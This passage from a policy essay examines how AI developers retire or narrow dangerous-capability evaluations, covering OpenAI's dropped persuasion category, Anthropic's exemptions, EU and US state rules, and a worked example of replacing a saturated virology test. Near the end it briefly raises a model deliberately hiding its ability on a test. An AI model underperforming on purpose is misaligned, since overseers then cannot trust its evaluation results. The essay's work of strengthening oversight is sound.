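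But OpenAI defines risk tiers only for the other three, not for manipulation. It describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may address these risks better than evaluating models before release. In announcing the document, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) promised further changes to the Preparedness Framework but did not mention persuasion. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, has sections on containing, monitoring and safeguarding models but none on persuasion. OpenAI recognises the risk again but does not appear to have restored the required test.

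Its preference for monitoring is reasonable for influence operations, where investigators can look for fake accounts and coordinated messages. Monitoring works less well when a single user has an ordinary-looking conversation. Labels on AI-generated content may not help much either, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive.

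### Testing fine-tuned versions

A developer can also keep a risk on its list but test fewer versions of a model for it. Testing only the original version can underestimate what a determined attacker could get from the model, because fine-tuning (additional training, usually on a small set of examples) can make it better at a particular task. For example, a model that does poorly on a biology test may do much better after someone fine-tunes it on laboratory protocols.

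In 2023 OpenAI promised to run its evaluations on model versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, without safeguards. It would repeat them as often as needed to catch any significant change, including whenever the effective computing power used for a model more than doubled. Since 2025 it has instead matched its methods to the access it expects users to have. Its example is fine-tuning a model before releasing the weights (the numbers that make up the model). It still tests a version that rarely refuses requests, with the best available tools.

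Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the new framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments", he wrote, although Goldman and Kahn report that he was happy overall with the update. The framework did drop the general requirement. The list of changes at the end includes "more detail" on how OpenAI brings out a model's abilities, but it omits this change. Mowshowitz also warned that the list was incomplete.

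The new rule makes sense for users who can reach a model only through OpenAI's own service and cannot fine-tune it. OpenAI also treats opening a model to fine-tuning as a possible reason for new tests. But the rule doesn't cover theft, because a thief's access isn't expected access. Someone who steals the weights can fine-tune the model however they like. Unless OpenAI fine-tunes the model itself, it won't know how much damage a thief could do, which it needs to know when deciding how strongly to protect the weights.

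OpenAI also gives less scrutiny to models it fine-tunes for its own products. If the original model was below the high threshold, a version that OpenAI fine-tunes, compresses or distils from it (by training a smaller model on its output) ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its abilities have increased significantly. This avoids a lot of repeated work, because most such versions are no more dangerous than the original, but the best evidence that an ability has increased usually comes from testing.

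The definition of a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, can narrow testing too. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. The same week it published the framework, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model.

### Models judged no more capable than earlier ones

Anthropic has applied similar reasoning to whole models. In 2025 its policy required a full assessment only for models that were "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed, meaning an increase equivalent to four times the effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. When it released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, Anthropic judged that the model met neither condition compared with Claude Opus 4. It ran automated tests for dangerous capabilities anyway,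 and repeated safety tests such as those for harmful requests.

When Anthropic skipped much of the manual testing of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, it compared the model with its most capable one. This comparison is less reassuring than the one for Opus 4.1 if the stronger model has tighter safeguards or fewer users. A model weaker than one restricted to selected customers can still be too dangerous to release to everyone.

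An exemption for models that are no more capable can be sound if other tests support it. It becomes circular if the developer needs the skipped tests to know whether the model qualifies. A hospital would make the same mistake if it reserved a scan for patients with hidden tumours when it needed the scan to find them.

Automated tests can show whether a model needs an uplift trial only if they are not saturated. Anthropic's tests for the most serious biological risks were largely saturated by the time of Opus 4.6. Skipping an uplift trial because saturated tests found no difference would mean relying on the least informative evidence available.

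Small tests also make comparisons between models imprecise. Suppose the old and new models each solve 60 of 100 independent cyber tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about -14 to +14 percentage points. A developer that wants to claim the new model is no more capable should set a noninferiority margin in advance, as in a clinical trial. With a margin of 5 points, it needs well over 1,000 tasks per model to have a good chance of showing that any increase is smaller than that. Few developers have that many hard tasks, so most have to acknowledge that the comparison is imprecise or give each model the manual tests as well.

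Small increases can also add up. If each of five models is 5% better than the one before, the last is about 22% better than the first, although no single step looks important. Anthropic's 2025 rule guarded against this by comparing a new model with the last fully assessed one and by adding the six-month limit. OpenAI's rule for fine-tuned versions has no such limit, although under its legal framework the company considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

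### Anthropic's move from thresholds to risk reports

Anthropic went further in February 2026 by rewriting its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions set out capability thresholds and the precautions a model would need after crossing them. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February, puts more weight on published plans for future safety work and on risk reports, in which the company makes its case for how much danger its models pose overall. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new version also weakened Anthropic's pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate, so that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

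The argument for the change is that thresholds are only as reliable as the tests used to apply them, and Anthropic was already relying on other evidence when it surveyed its staff about Opus 4.6. A risk report can combine test results, safeguards, monitoring and experience with earlier models, and it must include the reasoning that connects them.

Outsiders can then challenge that reasoning, as METR did with Anthropic's argument about automated research. METR would have had less to examine in a table of pass/fail results.

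But an overall judgement is harder to hold a company to than a fixed threshold. Anyone who sees a model's score can tell whether it has crossed a threshold, whereas the developer chooses which evidence to include in a risk report and how much weight to give it. The developer can also stop running an evaluation without changing its policy. And it can reach the same reassuring conclusion about successive models by different arguments, which makes it difficult to see whether the risk is growing.

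OpenAI's framework raises a similar concern. Since 2025 the company has combined test results with what it calls holistic judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the new version for explaining more clearly how evaluations and safeguards fit together, but concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

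Risk reports would be easier to trust if each one included a few of the same tests, with thresholds set before the results were known. Anthropic could still argue that a model above a threshold was safe enough to release, but readers would know it had exceeded the threshold and could judge the argument.

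## Review rules for changing an AI evaluation suite

Governments have begun to regulate how AI developers change their safety frameworks. Rules in Europe and three American states require a developer to explain such a change, but they barely cover the individual tests run under the framework. A developer can usually drop a single evaluation without telling the public.

### The EU Code of Practice

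The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, it must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not reached, and run evaluations that are at least state of the art. It must also look for other serious risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society.

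These duties make it harder to drop a whole category, as OpenAI did with persuasion. A signatory may use an alternative to tiers only for risks outside the Code's four. Manipulation is one of the four, but OpenAI's governance framework has no tiers for it, and the company's preference for monitoring after release is hard to reconcile with a duty to evaluate before release. OpenAI seems to fall short of the Code as worded, unless the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, accepts a looser reading.

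A signatory can change its framework without anyone's permission, but it must add a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of approving it. It must also reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to think the framework is inadequate, such as a serious incident.

The developer reports on each model separately. The AI Office receives all the evaluation results relevant to the model's risks, a description of how the developer ran and scored each test, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The public receives a summary only if it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The developer must keep a detailed description of its evaluations for at least ten years after the model's release, and must be able to show the AI Office its key decisions on request.

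The Code also discourages developers from keeping bad tests. A signatory must update a model's report if new developments seriously undermine the validity of its evaluations or greatly improve on its methods. A developer would also find it hard to call a saturated test state of the art.

A developer has lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which must either have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through the full assessment. For each risk, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm and know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. If the model meets these conditions for a risk, the developer can skip the independent outside evaluations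 for that risk. If it meets them for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that such models may not need a published summary either.

This exemption is stricter than the ones developers have written for themselves, because it requires current benchmarks and a safety margin for measurement error. But it disregards minor increases in capability, which can add up over several models. Requiring a fully assessed reference model should limit this, although the Code does not specify whether a model that used the exemption can serve as the reference for the next one. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. The exempted model can stay on sale during that time, even though its exemption relied on the reference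 model being safe.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If a developer makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material" or what counts as an adequate justification. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part.

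This law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Mass persuasion is not on the list. Had the law applied in April 2025, OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to justify dropping persuasion. Even if it did, its brief statement that these risks did not fit its criteria might have been enough.

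New York's governor signed a revised law on 27 March 2026 that closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same 30-day rule but calls for developers to describe their methods "in detail". The state can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for failing to follow their own frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the original limits were $10 million and $30 million, and that enforcement begins in January 2027. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered, so bad publicity will probably deter developers more.

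Illinois adds a yearly independent audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties follow a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied, sees unredacted documents, and must describe any material deviation and the reason for it. The developer pays for the audit, but neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* confirms that yearly independent audits remained in the bill that both chambers passed. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) calls the requirement the first of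 its kind. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

The Senate's version also required developers to publish their assessment summaries in a machine-readable format. Outsiders would then be able to compare one model's tests with the next model's automatically, instead of reading hundreds of pages of system cards.

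| | EU Code | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the framework | Changelog to the AI Office within five business days | New text and justification published within 30 days | Same 30-day rule, from 2028 |
| Harmful manipulation | Developer must assess it | Not listed | Not listed |
| Test results | Full results to the AI Office, public summary if necessary | Public summary | Public summary |
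| Outside check | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Developer describes its use of third parties | Yearly audit, from 2028 |
| Notice of dropping one test | None, unless the framework changes | None, unless the framework changes | None, unless the framework changes |

The state laws may not last in their current form. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes an executive order by President Trump that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and suggests that California's and New York's laws could be prime targets.

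### Dropping one test without notice

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run "automated tests and expert trials" for biological risk, then drops one of its five automated tests. The framework still describes the developer's testing accurately, so the developer has no modification to justify in California, New York or Illinois. Its next system card will summarise the four remaining tests and need not mention the fifth.

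In Europe, the AI Office could spot the change by comparing the two models' reports. The duty to write a changelog would not apply, because it covers updates to an existing report and a new model gets a new report. The developer may have to record its reasons for the change as a key decision, but the AI Office would have to know to ask for them.

A developer has less freedom to drop a test that its framework names, because it would have to either amend the framework or break it, and an Illinois auditor should notice. European signatories also cannot drop their last evaluation of a risk they are required to assess. All three states prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This prohibition might cover a system card that still presents a discontinued test as a safeguard.

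These exceptions give developers an incentive to be vague. A developer that names its tests and thresholds takes on duties that a vaguer competitor avoids, and in New York it also risks a fine. New York's requirement for detail may offset this a little.

Developers' own procedures do not fill the gap. California's law and the EU Code require developers to explain in their frameworks how they update them, but let them choose the procedure. OpenAI had a good rule in 2023 that required a summary of the evidence for and against a proposed change, but it applied to changes to the framework, not to single tests, and outsiders never saw such a summary for the change to persuasion. When Anthropic announced in a system card that it was ending its research suite, it gave more notice than these rules would require for tests its policy did not name.

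AI rules mostly name risks and leave the choice of tests to developers. This is sensible when a test can saturate within months, because a list set in law would soon be full of tests that no longer distinguish between models. In blood screening, by contrast, the FDA chooses the tests. No blood centre can drop the hepatitis B surface antigen (HBsAg) test on its own, but every centre has to keep paying for it while the FDA deliberates. AI developers could keep their freedom to choose tests and still publish a sentence or two whenever they drop or change one.

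### The 2025 deprecation proposal

*Deprecating Benchmarks*, a workshop paper by Ayrton San Joaquin and three colleagues, proposes a procedure for individual benchmarks. It gives seven reasons for retiring one:

- Scores have saturated.
- Models have memorised the questions or answers (contamination).
- The mix of examples is unbalanced, so a model that calls everything harmless scores well if nearly everything is harmless (statistical bias).
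- Too many of the answers are wrong, as in the virology section of MMLU, where one review found errors in 57% of the questions it analysed.
- The task no longer matters, as with unscrambling letters in a test of reasoning.
- The benchmark's assumptions no longer hold. For example, a test may ask a model to find one fact in a long text when real users need it to combine several.
- The meaning of the task or its labels has changed over time (semantic drift).

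Some of these faults can be repaired. If answers have leaked or the examples are unbalanced, the owner can remove or resample the affected questions and publish a new version, which the paper calls partial deprecation. If the task itself no longer matters, the owner usually has to retire the whole benchmark. Wrong answers can lead to either outcome, depending on how many there are.

The procedure has three steps. First, the owner assesses the benchmark by regularly checking scores and published criticism and asking users for their views. A government agency or industry panel can do this instead if the owner has lost interest or run out of money. San Joaquin and colleagues want a board of independent experts to review the decision, and an appeals process with a named contact and a timetable. An objector could use the appeal to propose a repair instead of full retirement. The second step is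 a report that gives the reasons, the date, any alternatives, and advice on how to read old scores. Third, the owner or agency notifies users, preferably through the channel that first announced the benchmark.

In one of their scenarios, a government safety institute finds that a test of whether models can help make controlled chemicals is faulty. The institute deprecates the test at once because it needs to monitor that ability reliably. The university group that built the test appeals and adds the data sources and compounds the institute asks for, and the institute then directs users to the improved version. Deprecating first and hearing the appeal afterwards suits a test that gives false reassurance.

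The paper also includes a sample report announcing a fictional retirement of most of the original SWE-bench in May 2025, effective that November. The retirement is based on real flaws, as human reviewers had rejected 68.3% of the problems they checked. The report recommends SWE-bench Verified instead, but OpenAI's audit discredited that benchmark three months after the fictional retirement took effect, which shows that a replacement needs as much checking as the test it replaces.

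BetterBench, a 2024 study by Reuel and colleagues, examined 24 benchmarks and found significant flaws even in common ones. *Deprecating Benchmarks* draws on it to recommend that anyone who cites a benchmark should give the version next to its name, so that readers can tell whether a score comes from a version its owner has withdrawn. Epoch AI did this when it labelled its repaired mathematics problems "v2".

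San Joaquin and colleagues worry mainly about benchmarks that people keep too long. Developers have little reason to retire a test that makes their models look good, and the people who built it want to protect their work. So the paper suggests that regulators publish lists of deprecated benchmarks and discourage their use, even by blocking access to models tested on them.

A developer may welcome the removal of a test for a dangerous ability, such as weapons knowledge, because a high score brings extra precautions, delay and bad publicity. The paper applies the same criteria to these tests as to tests of general knowledge, and the report it calls for needs to name an alternative only if one exists. That is adequate for a test of general knowledge but not for a saturated test of a dangerous ability.

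The paper deliberately sets no thresholds, so a developer could cite saturation at 85% or at 99%. It compares its criteria to case law, in which precedents accumulate, and predicts that the research community will add more. Until there are precedents, each proposal needs its own quantitative argument.

### A worked removal

In an invented example, a developer tests its models with 200 questions on why virology experiments fail. It treats a model that scores below 60% as lacking a skill that a weapon maker would need. A model that scores 60% or higher, or that another automated biology test flags, goes to an expert trial modelled on Anthropic's uplift trials. The expert trial takes up to 400 hours of experts' time. The latest model scored 97%, and the evaluation team wants to drop the questions.

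The team first writes down the test's purpose, which is to triage models for the expensive trial. It then reports what the test contributed for past models, along with those models' scores on a proposed replacement, which the team ran later on stored copies of the models.

| Model | Question set | Flagged by other automated tests | Expert trial | New tasks solved, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | No | Not run | 0 |
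| B | 52% | No | Not run | 1 |
| C | 66% | No | No dangerous help | 4 |
| D | 79% | No | No dangerous help | 8 |
| E | 91% | Yes | No dangerous help | 13 |
| F | 97% | Yes | No dangerous help | 19 |

Only the question set flagged models C and D, and both flags were false alarms. Its incremental yield is therefore zero in six models, but with so few, the true yield could be as high as 39%. The zero is also weak evidence because there may have been nothing to detect, as none of the four trials found a dangerous model.

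The case for removal must instead be that the question set no longer helps the developer choose which models need a trial. Every large model will now score above 60%, so all of them will need a trial under the current rule. If the team deleted the question set without changing anything else, the other automated tests alone would decide, and a model they failed to flag would not get a trial. The developer should therefore require a trial for every large model until it has accepted a replacement.

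The questions can still clear weaker models. They saved the developer two trials with models A and B, and could do the same for a small model next year. The team should propose limiting the test to small models rather than deleting it.

The replacement consists of 60 practical laboratory problems with open-ended answers. Before setting a threshold, the team gives them to ten virologists, who solve about half on average. The team decides that a model as good as the virologists must go to trial. Scores on 60 problems vary by chance, so the threshold has to be lower than 30. If solving 24 or more leads to a trial, a model that can truly solve half of such problems would miss the threshold about 5% of the time. A weaker model, able to solve 35% of them, would go to an unnecessary trial about a quarter of the time. The team accepts these unnecessary trials because it considers a missed danger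 far worse than 400 wasted hours.

All six past models solved fewer than 24 of the new problems, which agrees with the expert trials. But the new problems have never been tested on a dangerous model, so nobody knows how well they would detect one. The developer therefore runs the old questions, the new problems and the expert trial on its next two large models. If the trial finds that a model gives dangerous help even though it solved fewer than 24 problems, the replacement has failed. Testing two models could reveal a gross mistake, but two successes would prove little, since the error rate could still be as high as 78%. After those two models, the developer should keep running the expert trial on a random third of the models that solve fewer than 24 problems.

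It should also add 20 of the old questions to the new test. A model as strong as F would get fewer than 17 of them right only about 0.3% of the time, so a score that low would suggest a broken test run or a model hiding its ability.

The decision should not belong to the evaluation team, which wrote the proposal, or to whoever is responsible for the release date. The Code already suggests giving oversight of risk assessments to an executive who does not run research or products. That person decides here, after an outside evaluator has commented in writing. The developer then publishes both the comment and a short notice in its next system card:

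> We no longer use the virology question set to decide whether our large models need an expert trial. The last four large models all passed it, and the trials found that none of them gave dangerous help. A set of 60 laboratory problems will replace it after we have run both on two more models. Until then, every large model gets a trial. We still use the virology questions for small models.

The developer stores the test's questions, answers, scoring program and settings, along with past models and their responses, as a blood service freezes samples of donations. The EU's ten-year rule covers descriptions and results but not a runnable copy of the test. Once a year, an engineer should rerun the stored test on an old model and check that the score is the same, because unused software tends to stop working.

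The developer must reinstate the trial for every large model within 30 days if a trial or an outside evaluator finds that a model cleared by the new problems gives dangerous help, or if the problems leak into training data. It must also run a trial on every large model it released without one in the meantime. Bringing back only the question set would achieve nothing, since every large model would pass it. If three models in a row reach 24, the new problems no longer distinguish between models, and the team has to start again.

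| Step | Source |
|---|---|
| Write down the test's job | Medicine |
| Count what only this test found | Medicine |
| Name a replacement | *Deprecating Benchmarks*, if one exists, made compulsory here |
| Run both for a time | Medicine, as when every rat study went ahead during the ICH evaluation |
| Separate the decider from the proposer | Medicine, and the EU Code's division of roles |
| Invite outside comment | Medicine and *Deprecating Benchmarks* |
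| Publish the reason | EU and state rules on frameworks, extended to a single test |
| Keep a copy that can be rerun | *Deprecating Benchmarks*, beyond the EU rule on records |
| Test a random share of cleared models | Medicine |
| Write a reinstatement trigger | Medicine |

No existing rule requires the whole sequence for a single test. The parts that come from medicine mostly measure what the test contributed and reveal mistakes afterwards, while the existing AI rules mostly concern disclosure.

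### Objections to a removal procedure

The worked example doesn't require a developer to wait for permission, so it should suit developers who release models quickly. A medical review can take years, but Anthropic published system cards for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview two months apart. Most of the analysis in the example uses results the developer already has, and the old and new tests overlap during the ordinary testing of the next two models. Under the European Commission's Code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations, and a developer can run both tests in that period. If a test is giving false reassurance, the developer should stop relying on it immediately and publish the reason within 30 days, as California already requires for changes to a framework.

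The work is easier to justify for some tests than for others. In the example, the overlap requires two trials, which together take up to 800 hours of experts' time, though the old rule would have required those trials anyway. That much work would be excessive for retiring a general-knowledge benchmark. The full procedure should apply only to tests that help decide whether a model gets a trial, extra safeguards or a release. For any other test, a line in the system card is enough. Smaller companies also need some relief. The EU Code lets them give less detail in their reports, and the three state laws exempt developers with revenue of $500 million or less from the framework duties.

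Some tests contain information that could help an attacker, and publishing the questions would also let models memorise them. The notice in the example reveals no questions or answers. All three state laws let a developer redact material to protect public safety, cybersecurity or trade secrets if it describes, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the original for five years. Regulators and auditors can see more than the public. The AI Office receives samples from each evaluation, and an Illinois auditor can read unredacted documents on the developer's premises. The need for secrecy is a good reason to withhold a test's contents, but hardly ever a reason to conceal that the test has ended. There may be exceptions, such as a classified test whose name would reveal which weapon a government is worried about, and in those cases the developer can notify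 only the regulator.

The objection that heavy rules would discourage new tests is harder to answer. If every added test means more paperwork later, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to add fewer, or to run them informally and leave them out of its system cards. Outsiders would then know less than they do now. New York's fines could already have this effect, but enforcement has not begun, so it is too early to tell.

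Part of the answer is to keep the duty light by requiring developers to explain a removal instead of applying for approval. A developer could also introduce a new test as experimental and set a date by which it must either join the required set or lapse, much as the Dutch health system does with promising treatments. Developers could experiment freely until then, and the removal procedure would protect only the tests they had come to rely on.

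A minimum standard for testing would also help, because developers could not then avoid the paperwork by running very few evaluations. European signatories have such a standard. They must run state-of-the-art evaluations of four risks, regardless of what they commit to in their frameworks. The American laws let developers choose their tests, so a removal rule in California or New York would be more likely to discourage new tests than the same rule in Europe. Lawmakers in those states should probably begin by requiring only that each developer publish a list of the evaluations it has added or dropped since its last model.
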